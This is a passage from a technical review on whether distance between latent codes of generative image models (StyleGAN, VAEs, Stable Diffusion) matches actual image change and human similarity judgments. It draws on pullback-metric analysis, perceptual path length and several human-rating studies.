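The matrix JᵀJ is the pullback metric, which measures a small latent step δ by the size of the change it causes in the image. The same formula applies when images are compared by a trained network's features instead of their pixels, except that J then contains the derivatives of those features. Squared latent distance is δᵀδ, which is proportional to the squared image change in every direction only if JᵀJ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

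Suppose a generator turns two numbers into an "image" of two pixels:

g(z₁, z₂) = (10z₁, 0.1z₂)

The pullback metric has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a unit step in z₁ changes the image by 10 and a unit step in z₂ changes it by 0.1. Suppose the original code is (0, 0) and the label changes when z₁ reaches 1 or z₂ reaches 2.

| Code with a new label | Latent distance | Change in the image |
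|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 10 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.2 |

A search for the nearest latent code returns (1, 0), although the image changes 50 times as much as it would at (0, 2).

Unequal steps can also make two classifiers look equally robust. If one changes its label at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), both have a latent distance of 1, but the image has changed by 10 for the first classifier and by 0.1 for the second. This may have happened with the ordinary and noise-trained classifiers of Buzhinsky and his co-authors.

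These unequal changes can also make an explanation misleading. Suppose a classifier adds the two pixel values, so it is equally sensitive to both. In terms of the latent code, its score is 10z₁ + 0.1z₂, and the shortest latent path to the boundary runs in the direction (10, 0.1). Along this path the first pixel changes 10,000 times as much as the second. Someone looking at the counterfactual image would conclude that the classifier ignores the second pixel.

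If the codes come from a standard Gaussian prior, the first pixel varies between images with a standard deviation of 10, and the second with a standard deviation of 0.1. A unit latent step therefore changes either pixel by one standard deviation. For this generator, latent distance equals the Mahalanobis distance between the images, so it measures how unusual a change is rather than how large. An explanation might reasonably minimise latent distance for that reason, but this argument depends on the generator being linear.

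### The same images with different distances

A nonlinear generator can keep the same prior and produce the same images while the distances between codes change. For example, with a two-dimensional standard Gaussian prior, a twist can rotate each code about the origin by an angle π(r − 1), where r is the code's length. Codes of length 1 stay where they are, and codes of length 2 make a half turn. The twist preserves every code's length and every region's area. Since the Gaussian density depends only on length, the prior stays the same.

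A second generator could first undo the twist and then apply the original generator. It would produce the same images with the same probabilities, so no one could tell the two generators apart from their images, however many they collected. But the two generators give different latent distances between the same images. Suppose the original image has the code (1, 0), and two other images, A and B, both have the new label.

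| Image | Code in the first generator | Distance from the original | Code in the second generator | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| A | (2, 0) | 1 | (−2, 0) | 3 |
| B | (−1, 0) | 2 | (−1, 0) | 2 |

The nearest label change is A with the first generator and B with the second, although the pictures, their probabilities and the classifier are the same. Latent distance therefore can't be a general measure of how unusual a change is.

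The same twist works in a code of 512 numbers when applied to two of them, with the rest unchanged. The basic GAN objective only compares images, so the twisted generator gets the same score as the original. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this generator, but the distances still depend on the network's design and on randomness in its training.

### Which distances can be learned from data

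A quantity is identifiable if every model that fits the data equally well gives it the same value. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved that geodesic distance under the pullback metric is identifiable. This distance is the length of the shortest path between two codes, where a path's length is the sum of the image changes over many small steps along it. In the twist example, a path through the second latent space gives the same sequence of images as the corresponding path through the first, so the two paths have the same length.

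They also proved that L2 distance between codes is identifiable only if the generator's image manifold is flat (has zero curvature). One would have to impose flatness on the generator, which would restrict the images it can produce.

The proof for geodesic distance requires a smooth generator that gives different images for different codes, and a small step in any latent direction must change the image. The proof covers only comparisons between generators that can produce the same set of images. PGGAN doesn't meet the requirements for the generator because it gives the same image for z and 2z, and an ordinary VAE may not meet them either.

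To test the result, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starting points on each of two datasets. The models for handwritten digits used two-number codes and met all the conditions. The models for portraits were VAEs with 64-number codes, which might produce the same image from different codes. For the same 100 pairs of test images, they computed both distances in every model and divided the standard deviation across models by the mean. Geodesic distances varied less on both datasets, by a margin far too large to be chance.

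Some of the variation in L2 distance may be harmless. If one model's distances are all 20% larger than another's, the measured variation goes up but the nearest code stays the same. The experiment didn't separate such changes of scale from changes in ranking. In the paper's example, the geodesic and straight paths also gave very similar portraits, so the geodesic helps more by making distances repeatable than by improving the images.

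Identifiability alone doesn't make a distance useful. As Syrota and colleagues point out, a distance that is 0 between identical codes and 1 between any others is also identifiable. Geodesic distance also depends on how one compares images at each small step, so one must again choose between pixels and perceptual features. It is much slower to compute, because each pair of codes needs its own search for the shortest path. That path can pass through codes for which the generator had little training. To discourage this, Syrota and colleagues trained eight decoders for each model and took the decoders' disagreement into account.

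*Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) describes the pullback metric as a standard tool for studying the latent spaces of generative models. Some counterfactual methods now follow geodesics, but most that measure latent distance use L2 or L1.

### Perceptual path length in StyleGAN

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced StyleGAN and a measure of how smoothly images change along a path through the latent space. They called it perceptual path length and computed it as follows:

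1. Draw two random codes and choose a random point on the path between them.
2. Move along the path by a tiny fraction of its length, ε = 0.0001.
3. Generate the images before and after the step, crop them to the face and measure the perceptual distance between them with a version of LPIPS.
4. Divide by ε², because this version of LPIPS grows with the square of a small change.
5. Average over 100,000 such steps.

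The paths were spherical in Z, where codes follow a Gaussian prior, and straight in W, the intermediate space. A lower value means the image changes less along the path.

| Generator, trained on faces | Latent space | Perceptual path length |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, without a mapping network | Z | 412.0 |
| Traditional, with an eight-layer mapping network | Z | 896.2 |
| The same generator | W | 324.5 |
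| StyleGAN, final version | W | 234.0 |

The second and third rows are the most informative because they describe the same generator. The paths in Z and W join the same pairs of images, but the average in Z is 2.8 times as large. The measure is quadratic, so a typical small step along the Z path changes the image about 1.7 times as much as one along the W path. The images along the Z path therefore change more in total between the two endpoints, change less evenly, or both.

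Karras and colleagues attribute the warping of Z to its fixed prior. Suppose the training photographs include men and people with long hair, but no men with long hair. The prior fills the whole latent space, and the generator has to map every part of it to images that resemble the training data. It must therefore bend the space so that no part produces a man with long hair. Codes in W don't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

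The Gaussian-noise justification for squared L2 distance applies in Z, but Z is more warped than W. It doesn't apply in W, which is smoother, because the codes there don't follow a standard Gaussian.

Better images don't imply a better latent space either. Adding the mapping network to the traditional generator improved its FID from 5.25 to 4.87 but more than doubled the path length in Z. Path lengths also rose slowly during training while FID kept improving.

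W also has gaps, regions where the mapping network never produces codes and the images are worse. A straight line in W can cross these gaps. When Karras and colleagues measured perceptual path length only at the ends of the paths, it fell from 324.5 to 212.2 in W for the traditional generator, but hardly changed in Z. A search for the nearest code with a different label can also enter these gaps.

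### A few directions carry most of the change

Perceptual path length averages over random paths, so it doesn't show how much the effect of a step depends on its direction. Wang and Ponce (2021) measured this in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, using a pullback metric based on LPIPS. They computed the metric's eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the squared image change per squared unit of latent step along the corresponding eigenvector. They then counted how many of the largest eigenvalues make up 99% of the total.

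| Generator | Latent space | Numbers in the code | Directions that carry 99% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, clothing | Input | 120 | 17 |
| BigGAN, 1,000 kinds of object | Input | 256 | 10 |
| PGGAN, faces | Input | 512 | 57 |
| StyleGAN2, faces at 512 pixels | Z | 512 | 7 |
| StyleGAN2, faces at 512 pixels | W | 512 | 153 |
| StyleGAN2, cats | Z | 512 | 8 |
| StyleGAN2, cats | W | 512 | 23 |

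In BigGAN, the eigenvalues covered more than six orders of magnitude. Each eigenvalue is the square of the rate at which the image changes along one latent direction, so the same latent step can change the image over a thousand times as much in one direction as in another. With the object class held fixed, the strongest directions changed which way the head faced, its size and how close it was. Weaker ones changed the background, the shading or a few details of fur.

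These differences come mostly from the generator and its training rather than from LPIPS. When Wang and Ponce replaced LPIPS with squared pixel error or SSIM in three of the generators, the entries of the pullback metric correlated with those from LPIPS at 0.94 to 0.99 on average. When they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, the eigenvalues became more equal. Wang and Ponce suggest that real photographs may vary greatly in a few ways and only slightly in many others, and that the generator reproduces this pattern. If so, latent distance would partly measure how unusual a change is, as in the linear example.

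People noticed the differences too. In a check with 185 participants, 93.5% reported seeing a change along the ten strongest directions and 48.5% along the ten weakest, even though the steps in the strong directions were 5 to 10 times shorter.

Earlier researchers rarely mentioned such large differences, which Wang and Ponce attribute to an "illusion of isotropy", meaning that the space appears to be the same in every direction. A random direction is a mixture of all the eigenvectors, so its squared rate of change is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. In a code of n numbers, the variance of this average between random directions is 2/(n + 2) times the variance of the eigenvalues. For BigGAN, the ratio is 1/129. Random steps of the same length therefore change the image by fairly similar amounts, even though steps along individual eigenvectors change it by very different amounts.

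This weakens the original evidence for latent distance. Zhu and his co-authors showed that adding Gaussian noise to the code of a shirt gave similar-looking shirts, but this tested only random directions. In a search for the nearest label change, the direction depends on the classifier and the generator, and may be one of the extreme directions that random noise almost never isolates. Perceptual path length has the same weakness, since a path between random codes also mixes many directions. According to Wang and Ponce, this may be why training StyleGAN2 with a path-length penalty didn't make its eigenvalues equal.

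The weak directions probably also explain how Wen and colleagues found nearly identical PGGAN faces whose codes were 25 apart. In the PGGAN that Wang and Ponce measured, 455 of the 512 directions together carry 1% of the total. If the pullback metric stayed constant, a step confined to those 455 directions would cause about 1% as much squared image change as a random step of the same length. The metric varies over a distance of 25, so this is only a rough guide.

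If the strong and weak directions are the same everywhere, one fixed set of weights could correct latent distance throughout the space. Wang and Ponce compared the metric at different codes by correlating the logarithms of the rates of change. The average correlation was 0.93 in BigGAN. In the StyleGAN models, it was 0.87 to 0.90 in W but only 0.62 to 0.73 in Z. A fixed correction might therefore work reasonably well in BigGAN and W, and less well in Z. Even a high correlation between logarithms mainly shows agreement on orders of magnitude, so substantial errors could remain.

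### Comparing latent distance with a perceptual metric

The pullback metric describes small steps, whereas Shukor and colleagues studied much larger distances, between portraits of different people. They encoded real portraits in StyleGAN2's W+ space, drew 600 random pairs and subtracted the perceptual distance between the images from the latent distance between their codes. They computed perceptual distance from the features of VGG16, a trained vision network. The difference had a mean of −1.185 and a standard deviation of 0.970. They concluded from this that latent distance is inconsistent with perceptual distance.

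The mean by itself is weak evidence, because multiplying every latent distance by a constant would change it. A second test avoids this problem by taking three random portraits and comparing which of two is closer to the third. Latent distance gave the same answer as VGG16 in 58% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

They then trained a normalizing flow to convert each W+ code into a new code of the same size, so that squared L2 distances between new codes would match the VGG16 distances. The mean difference fell to 0.035, the standard deviation fell to 0.384, and agreement on the triplets rose to 83%. The conversion is reversible and so adds no information, which means the W+ codes already contained much of what was needed to predict the VGG16 distances, but L2 distance in W+ reflected it poorly. Some improvement was to be expected, since they trained the conversion on the same perceptual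 distance they used to test it.

The reference for the 58% figure was VGG16 rather than people. The figure also comes from comparing random portraits, which usually differ in many ways at once, whereas a counterfactual search compares a portrait with altered versions of itself. Latent distance might do better on such small changes, although the results on weak and strong directions give little reason to expect it.

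### Distance along one meaningful direction

The strongest favourable evidence comes from Nitzan, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *LARGE*, who used distances in StyleGAN's latent space to estimate attributes such as age and the angle of a head. They didn't measure the distance between two codes. They measured how far a single code lies from a boundary that separates, for example, faces turned left from faces turned right:

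d = w · n + b

Here w is the code, n is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, and b is a constant. The value is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. To convert this value into degrees or years, they fitted a straight line, which takes as few as two labelled images.

For head angle, this distance was nearly linear in the angle in degrees (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect line). For age, the average error was 7.46 years with 20 labelled images. CORAL, a method designed for tasks like age estimation, needed about 20,000 labelled images to reach 7.59 years. The comparison slightly favours the latent method, which also relied on a generator trained on tens of thousands of unlabelled faces and on a text-and-image model to find the direction from "young face" to "old face".

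Nitzan and colleagues also measured distance to a boundary in four other spaces: raw pixels, the top 30 principal components of the pixels, the features of a classifier trained for the attribute, and GHFeat, which are features from another StyleGAN encoder. Latent distance gave clearly smaller errors than all of them, and some of the others did worse than always guessing the average. Higher-degree curves were no more accurate than a straight line, even with 1,000 labelled images.

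The boundary method works well, even though L2 distance agrees poorly with a perceptual metric, because it needs only one conversion factor, which the labelled images provide. In the two-pixel generator, multiplying distance along z₁ by 10 gives the exact change in the first pixel. But an L2 distance of 1 can mean a change of 10, 0.1 or anything in between, so no single factor works. L2 distance in a 512-number code combines 512 directions, each of which would need its own factor.

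Distance to a boundary also excludes movement parallel to the boundary. Two codes for the same face might be 25 apart in L2 distance and still give the same age, if their difference has no component along the age direction. Conversely, a large difference in age may barely affect L2 distance, since any single direction contributes on average only 1/512 of the squared distance between two independent Gaussian codes.

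Even for one attribute, the method had to correct for unequal effects. The boundaries were in W, while the photographs' codes were in W+, where the vectors for early layers control pose and those for later layers mostly control colour. Nitzan and colleagues therefore weighted each layer by how much it had to change to produce the edit. Plain L2 distance in W+ weights all layers equally, which may partly explain the 58% agreement with VGG16.

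These results support a narrower use of latent distance, as a measure along a calibrated direction. If a classifier's label changes as a portrait moves along the age direction, one can report how many years older the face had to become and compare that figure between classifiers. The results don't support using latent distance in an unrestricted search, which may move in a direction that no one has calibrated or even named. Nitzan and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship for every attribute they tested, but they don't expect it to hold for every attribute. Some attributes have no direction that changes them alone, and the method works less well on images unlike the generator's training images.

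### Newer autoencoders and diffusion models

Unequal steps also occur in the autoencoders of recent image generators. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, used the pullback metric to estimate how much a decoder expands a small volume around each code. Expansion was nearly uniform for the portraits in CelebA but varied much more between images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of object. Images with more edges and texture seemed to have higher expansion. Within a single code, some entries affected the image more than others.

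The same latent distance may therefore mean a larger pixel change in a photograph of a leafy tree than in one of a clear sky. Averages over many photographs, such as those used to score classifiers, mix these scales. The uniform result for portraits is only partly reassuring because volume combines all directions, so a decoder that stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another tenfold leaves the volume unchanged.

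Developers can also change how much a latent step alters the image while barely changing reconstruction quality. In *What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?*, Yue, Hu and colleagues (2026) moved codes in random directions by 0.1 to 2 times their own length and measured the LPIPS distance between the original and resulting images. They averaged the distances, giving the smallest step nearly three quarters of the weight. An autoencoder trained mainly for reconstruction scored 0.320. Adding three training terms, including one that penalises large image changes between neighbouring codes, lowered the score to 0.170. The reconstruction FID was 0.24 before and 0.26 after.

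Two autoencoders can reproduce photographs about equally well even though the same relative latent step changes the image almost twice as much in one as in the other. A label change at a given latent distance would then correspond to a different amount of image change in each. The test used random directions, so it could have missed large differences between individual directions. Yue and colleagues also warn that a decoder that barely responds to its code would score well.

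Autoencoder codes can still reflect coarse differences in content. *Image Difference Quantification Using Autoencoder-Based Latent Representations* (Sharma, Yim and Forlines, 2026) compared codes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two codes point in the same direction. The similarity averaged 0.79 for two dogs, 0.77 for two cats and 0.32 for a dog and a cat. But telling dogs from cats is much easier than ranking small changes to an image of one dog.

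Researchers usually interpolate between the noise codes of diffusion models along straight or spherical paths, according to *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models* (2025). *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) proposes a different metric for Stable Diffusion's noise space and evaluates it partly by the total LPIPS distance along a sequence of nine interpolated images. Its paths preserved fine detail, whereas paths that followed high probability density lost texture. These experiments tested paths between two given images, so they don't show whether the new metric would also be better for finding the nearest image with a different label.

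Distance along a single direction may be harder to use with diffusion models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *LatentGandr* that these models lack the clearly defined directions for attributes such as age or expression found in GANs. Latent diffusion models are somewhat easier to interpret, but their directions still correspond less closely to visible attributes than those of GANs.

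## Whether people judge images close in latent space to be similar

The most direct comparison of latent distance with human judgment comes from Mecke, Buschek and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Lands Between*. They generated 40 base faces with StyleGAN2 and 28 comparison faces for each, making 1,120 pairs. Each of 100 participants rated the similarity of the faces in 112 pairs from 0 to 100 and said whether each pair showed the same person. Ten people judged each pair, which gave 11,200 ratings.

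The comparison faces for each base face were

- an exact copy
- six small random moves, at three distances from the base code in each of two random directions
- three unrelated faces, which were other base faces
- nine interpolated faces, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the base code to the code of each unrelated face
- nine optimised faces, which a search program had altered to make a face recogniser take them for the base face.

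The table lists the averages in order of latent distance.

| Comparison face | Latent distance | LPIPS distance | Rated similarity | "Same person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | 97.8 | 98% |
| Random move, short | 19 | 0.24 | 88.5 | 84% |
| Interpolated, a quarter of the way | 34 | 0.37 | 73.3 | 59% |
| Random move, medium | 38 | 0.36 | 71.0 | 53% |
| Random move, long | 57 | 0.43 | 57.5 | 34% |
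| Interpolated, halfway | 68 | 0.56 | 31.4 | 13% |
| Interpolated, three quarters of the way | 102 | 0.64 | 15.3 | 2% |
| Unrelated face | 136 | 0.67 | 11.3 | 2% |
| Optimised, loose target | 184 | 0.64 | 21.9 | 5% |
| Optimised, medium target | 217 | 0.61 | 32.5 | 11% |
| Optimised, strict target | 280 | 0.55 | 51.7 | 31% |

Average similarity falls at every step as latent distance rises, from the exact copy to the unrelated faces, even though the list mixes random moves with interpolated faces. The optimised faces are an exception, because they had codes further from the base code than an unrelated face's, yet people found them more similar to the base face.

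Mecke and colleagues also correlated each distance with judged identity, the share of raters who said the two faces showed the same person. A distance that matched these judgments perfectly would have a correlation of −1.

| Faces | Latent distance | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated | −0.719 | −0.738 |
| Small random moves | −0.634 | −0.710 |
| Optimised | +0.347 | −0.494 |
| All kinds together | −0.453 | −0.814 |

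Latent distance predicted judged identity nearly as well as LPIPS for interpolated faces, but much less well over all the pairs. Over all the pairs, a straight line fitted to latent distance would explain about 21% of the variation in judged identity, against 66% for LPIPS. However, about a third of the pairs were optimised faces, and latent distance would probably have scored better with fewer of them.

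### Why the correlation reversed for optimised faces

The search program started from the code of an unrelated face. It tried codes around it, used a face recogniser called Dlib to measure each resulting face's distance from the base face, and moved towards the codes that gave smaller distances. Mecke and colleagues saved the first face to fall below each of the distances 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. By default, Dlib treats two faces as the same person if the distance between them is below 0.6.

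The three saved faces are therefore stages of a single search. On average, the search started at a latent distance of 136 from the base code and moved out to 184, 217 and then 280, while rated similarity rose from 11 to 22, 32 and 52. The faces with the largest latent distances came from late in the search, when they looked most like the base face, so distance and rated similarity are positively correlated. A programming error let some worse-scoring faces into the groups for 0.5 and 0.4, which makes the stages less distinct than intended.

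The search did not penalise latent distance. In a code of 512 numbers, a step with a large random component is nearly at right angles to the line back to the base code. Such steps probably moved the code further away even as the face came to resemble the base face. The resemblance was also far from complete, since people said in 69% of cases that the faces that met the strict target showed someone else, although Dlib accepted 99% of those faces.

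A nearest-code search starts from the original code and is meant to stay close to it, so the positive correlation doesn't predict how people would judge its results. The search relies on close codes giving similar images, whereas the optimised faces show that distant codes can give similar images, as Wen and colleagues had already found with PGAN.

"Latent distance matches human judgment" can thus mean at least three things:

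- Along a single path through the latent space, images further from the start look more different from it.
- For arbitrary pairs of images, the pair with the larger latent distance looks more different.
- Among images found by optimising against a classifier, those with a smaller latent distance look more like the original.

An explanation based on the nearest latent code with a different label relies on people judging an image found by optimisation to be similar to the original when the two are close in latent space. But most of the evidence concerns paths through latent space and arbitrary pairs of images.

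### Arbitrary pairs of faces

The best result for arbitrary pairs comes from a generator much simpler than a GAN. Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022), in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, used the Basel Face Model, a 3D model built from scans of 200 adults. It describes a face with 398 numbers, half for shape and half for colouring, which graphics software uses to draw the face. Each number is the face's distance from the average face, in standard deviations, along one direction in which the scanned faces varied. L2 distance therefore measures the difference between two faces relative to how much real people's faces vary.

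To cover a wide range of distances, the researchers made 232 pairs of faces by combining eight code lengths, from 0 to 40, with eight angles between the codes, from 0 to 180 degrees. Twenty-six people arranged the pairs on a large touchscreen, eight at a time, placing a pair higher the more different its two faces looked. Example pairs marked the two ends of the scale, "identical" and "maximum difference".

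Latent distance predicted these judgments well. A straight line had a goodness of fit of 0.82, and an S-shaped curve fit slightly better, at 0.86. The curve flattens at both ends because people barely distinguished between pairs whose images were very close together, or between pairs whose images were very far apart.

No measure can predict everyone's judgments perfectly, because people disagree. In this study, the judgments of different participants correlated at 0.80 on average, and those of the same participant in two sessions at 0.85. Jozwik and colleagues used this disagreement to estimate a noise ceiling, the score that the best possible measure would reach. Latent distance scored slightly below the ceiling. Of the 15 other measures they compared, only two did significantly better than latent distance: the features of a network trained to recognise people, and a 2D model of facial shape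 and appearance.

They also tested whether the direction of a latent difference mattered. Six months later, 15 of the participants judged new faces whose latent codes had the same lengths and angles as before but pointed in different directions. These judgments correlated with the earlier ones at 0.76 to 0.77, compared with 0.85 when the same people had judged the same faces twice. Direction therefore seems to matter only a little, and the six-month gap may explain part of the drop.

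But the directions were random, so testing them could miss extreme ones, as in Wang and Ponce's "illusion of isotropy". Jozwik and colleagues found that distance in the first 50 components predicted judgments almost as well as distance in the whole space, and suggest that the later components have less visible effects. A search confined to those later components might move a long way without changing the image's appearance much.

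The wide range of distances in the experiment, from 0 to 80, also helped. Two random codes from a 398-dimensional standard Gaussian are about √796, or 28.2, apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1. Ranking pairs at distances of 10 and 60 by similarity is much easier than ranking pairs at 27.5 and 28.5. Latent distance can therefore predict similarity judgments well across the whole range and still be almost useless for predicting which of two randomly drawn pairs looks more alike.

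Random codes from a GAN's Gaussian prior are also nearly all the same distance apart. Mecke and colleagues found that neither latent distance nor LPIPS correlated significantly with judged identity for unrelated faces, but only 2% of those ratings were "same person", so there was little variation to predict. A narrow range of distances may also partly explain why Shukor and colleagues found so little agreement between latent distance and a perceptual distance on random portraits. Their comparison did not use human raters.

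Finally, all the faces looked straight ahead under the same lighting. The Basel Face Model's latent code doesn't encode pose or lighting, whereas a GAN's code also determines pose, background and hair. A result for the Basel model therefore may not hold for StyleGAN.

### What random pairs hide

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, studied how much a good score on random pairs proves. Several of them had worked on the Basel study. They trained six networks with the same architecture but different tasks:

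- two learned to identify people, one from photographs and one from synthetic Basel faces
- two were VAEs, again one trained on photographs and one on synthetic faces
- one learned to recover the shape, colouring, pose and lighting from which graphics software had drawn a synthetic face
- one learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs.

They then collected judgments from 864 people, who arranged pairs of faces, six pairs at a time, by how different the two faces in each pair looked. The pictures were Basel faces seen from the front, Basel faces with turned heads, or photorealistic faces from StyleGAN3. For each type, half of the sets contained random pairs. For the other half, the researchers adjusted random faces by gradient ascent until the six networks' rankings of which pairs were most different diverged as much as possible.

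On random pairs of frontal faces, no network predicted human judgments significantly better than any other. Guo and colleagues explain that faces that differ in one way usually differ in others too. Two people with different bone structure also tend to differ in skin colour and texture, so a measure that responds only to colour can rank random pairs about as well as one that responds to bone structure. In the earlier Basel study, the average correlation between the predictions of the 16 measures was 0.81.

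Some networks did clearly worse than others on the adjusted pairs, which separate these differences. The results for the two autoencoders varied with the pictures.

| Faces | Pairs | Autoencoder trained on photographs | Autoencoder trained on synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, frontal | Random | No significant difference from any network | No significant difference from any network |
| Basel, frontal | Chosen for disagreement | Among the best four | Among the worst two |
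| Basel, turned heads | Random | Among the best three | Worse than the best three |
| Basel, turned heads | Chosen for disagreement | Among the best two | Worse than the best two |
| StyleGAN3 | Random | Worse than the best network | Worse than the best network |
| StyleGAN3 | Chosen for disagreement | Worse than the best two | Worse than the best two |

For the StyleGAN3 faces, the network trained to identify people in photographs did best on random pairs and tied for best with the object network on the adjusted pairs. With all conditions combined, both autoencoders did significantly worse than those two networks and the network trained to recover shape and lighting. Guo and colleagues suggest that autoencoders must keep the low-level detail needed to rebuild every pixel, which matters less to people. All six networks stayed below the noise ceiling.

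These results don't directly measure latent distance in a generator, because StyleGAN3 supplied pictures but nobody compared human judgments with the distances between its codes. For each network, the researchers measured distances in every layer and used the layer that best predicted the other participants' judgments. Even the autoencoders' scores may therefore come from an intermediate layer, whereas a counterfactual method would measure distance in the final code of 500 numbers. A counterfactual method also has no human judgments to use in choosing a layer.

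The study does weaken the case for latent distance that rests on arbitrary pairs. If very different measures score equally well on random pairs, a high score is poor evidence that any one of them would still work on images that differ a lot in one way but little in others. A search for a label change could easily find such images if the classifier relies on a single texture or a patch of background.

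### Evenly spaced codes and unevenly spaced shapes

The clearest test with images other than faces used simple black outlines. Morgenstern, Hartmann and colleagues (2021), in *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity*, trained a GAN on more than 25,000 animal silhouettes. The GAN produced new outlines that looked like objects but that people rarely named the same way, so participants were less likely to judge two shapes as similar only because both were rabbits, for example.

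They compared the GAN's latent space with ShapeComp, a perceptual model they had built. ShapeComp combines 109 measurements of an outline, such as its area and compactness, into 22 dimensions. They did not fit any part of the model to human judgments, but ShapeComp's distances correlated at 0.91 with the average dissimilarity ratings that 14 people gave to 250 pairs of GAN shapes.

The researchers then made sets of shapes that were evenly spaced in the GAN's latent space and asked 16 people to arrange each set by similarity. They had chosen four of the sets because ShapeComp predicted uneven spacing. People's arrangements were uneven too. In one set, for example, they placed the thin shapes close together. ShapeComp predicted these distortions better than a model that added random noise to the GAN codes, so random placement errors alone don't explain them.

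Four other sets were evenly spaced in the GAN's latent space and almost evenly spaced in ShapeComp. For three of them, people's arrangements matched ShapeComp's predictions about as closely as disagreement between people allowed. For the fourth, people gave more weight than ShapeComp to certain features, such as what looked like a tail.

Equal latent distances can therefore look unequal even for plain outlines with no texture, lighting or background. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because Morgenstern and colleagues chose the sets because they agreed or disagreed with ShapeComp. Even in the sets that disagreed, distances in the two spaces correlated at 0.59 to 0.75, so latent distance still captured much of the arrangement.

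### Images along one path

The evidence for latent distance is strongest when it is used to order images along a path, such as the interpolated faces of Mecke and colleagues. Every step on a straight path goes in the same direction, so it matters much less that a GAN's output changes more in some directions than in others.

Son, Walther and Mack, psychologists at the University of Toronto, extended the idea to rooms with "scene wheels". They drew circles in the latent space of a StyleGAN trained on images of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms, and generated an image at each of 360 points around each circle. The university's article *'Scene wheel' could help explain why eyewitness testimony is unreliable* describes the result as a continuous loop in which tables turn into desks and mirrors become framed pictures.

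The latent distance between two images on a wheel depends on the wheel's radius r and the angle θ between them:

distance = 2r sin(θ/2)

One hundred people rated the similarity of pairs of images from wheels with five radii around each of five centres. Average similarity fell steadily as the angle between the images grew, and it fell faster on larger wheels, where the same angle covers a greater latent distance. Two images 30 degrees apart are 4.1 apart on a wheel of radius 8 and 16.6 apart on a wheel of radius 32. These direct judgments support latent distance as a measure of similarity, both around a wheel and across wheels of different sizes.

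In a separate memory test, 20 people saw a picture of a room for one second. After a delay of about a second, they moved a cursor around the wheel until the picture matched the one they remembered. Their errors in degrees were smaller on larger wheels, where neighbouring images differ more.

Bates, Alvarez and Gershman (2024), in *Scaling models of visual working memory to natural images*, used these data to compare several measures of similarity. For each measure, they computed how similar the remembered image was to each of the 360 options, added random noise to the scores and took the option with the highest score as the simulated answer. They then checked whether the images with large simulated errors were also the ones on which people made large errors.

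| Measure of similarity | Rank correlation with human errors |
|---|---|
| Average red, green and blue values | 0.24 |
| Raw pixels | 0.70 |
| VAE codes | 0.77 |
| Features of three large vision networks | 0.83 to 0.85 |

Raw pixels did well here because the radius accounts for much of the difference in difficulty. Pixels and VAE codes reproduced the average error at each radius as well as the best networks did. Bates and colleagues therefore also compared images on wheels of the same radius. The vision networks still predicted some of the variation in difficulty, and did better than the pixels and the VAE.

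L2 distance in the GAN's latent space can't predict any of that variation. On wheels of the same radius, every image has the same set of latent distances to the other 359, so latent distance predicts that they are all equally hard to remember. It correctly predicts that a wheel of radius 32 is easier than one of radius 8, but not which rooms on a given wheel people will confuse.

Memory errors are also only an indirect measure of similarity. Westebbe, Liang and Blaser (2024), in *The Accuracy and Precision of Memory for Natural Scenes*, pointed out that a GAN's space of bedrooms has no natural unit, so errors on scene wheels can only be measured in degrees. They replaced the wheels with videos of three 90-metre walks through parks and measured errors in metres. People were more precise on walks where the scenes looked more alike, although Westebbe and colleagues had expected them to be less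 precise. This result is a reason to give the similarity ratings for scene wheels more weight than the memory results.

### Jumps along a diffusion model's path

Paths through the noise of a diffusion model can be less smooth. Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and perceptual scaling of high-resolution naturalistic images using Stable Diffusion*, wanted series of pictures that changed gradually, for use in experiments on perception and memory. They used Stable Diffusion XL, which generates an image from a text prompt and a noise code, and prepared a series for each of 108 subjects, such as a fish or a lake island:

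1. They generated 60 images from one prompt with different noise codes and chose two that LPIPS rated as fairly similar.
2. They generated 200 images along a spherical path between the two noise codes, with the prompt unchanged.
3. They measured LPIPS distances between these images and selected ten whose distance from the starting image rose in roughly equal steps.
4. They asked people to compare the ten images and reordered them to fit the answers.

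The picture sometimes changed abruptly between neighbouring codes, even when the researchers divided the path into as many as 1,000 steps. Taking every twentieth image or so would therefore have produced visually uneven steps, so they used LPIPS to help space the images by how much the picture changed rather than by how far the code had moved.

They used LPIPS before asking people because it requires few resources. In the comparison task, a participant sees a reference image and says which of two others is more similar to it. There are almost four million such questions for each subject with 200 images, but only 360 with ten. The 1,113 participants in the final sample each answered 288 questions.

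Human judgments were still necessary because the LPIPS order only partly matched the human order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. That correlation is for LPIPS, not latent distance, and the study doesn't give one for the order of the noise codes. Pettini and colleagues also found that LPIPS distances were harder to compare between images of different subjects than between images of the same subject, so the same value may mean a different amount of visible change for a fish and a chair.

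In a final test, 240 people saw a picture and, eight seconds later, had to tell it from another in the same series. The human-corrected order predicted which pictures they confused, since they were most accurate when the two were far apart in that order and least accurate when they were close. Nobody ran the same test with an order based only on latent distance.

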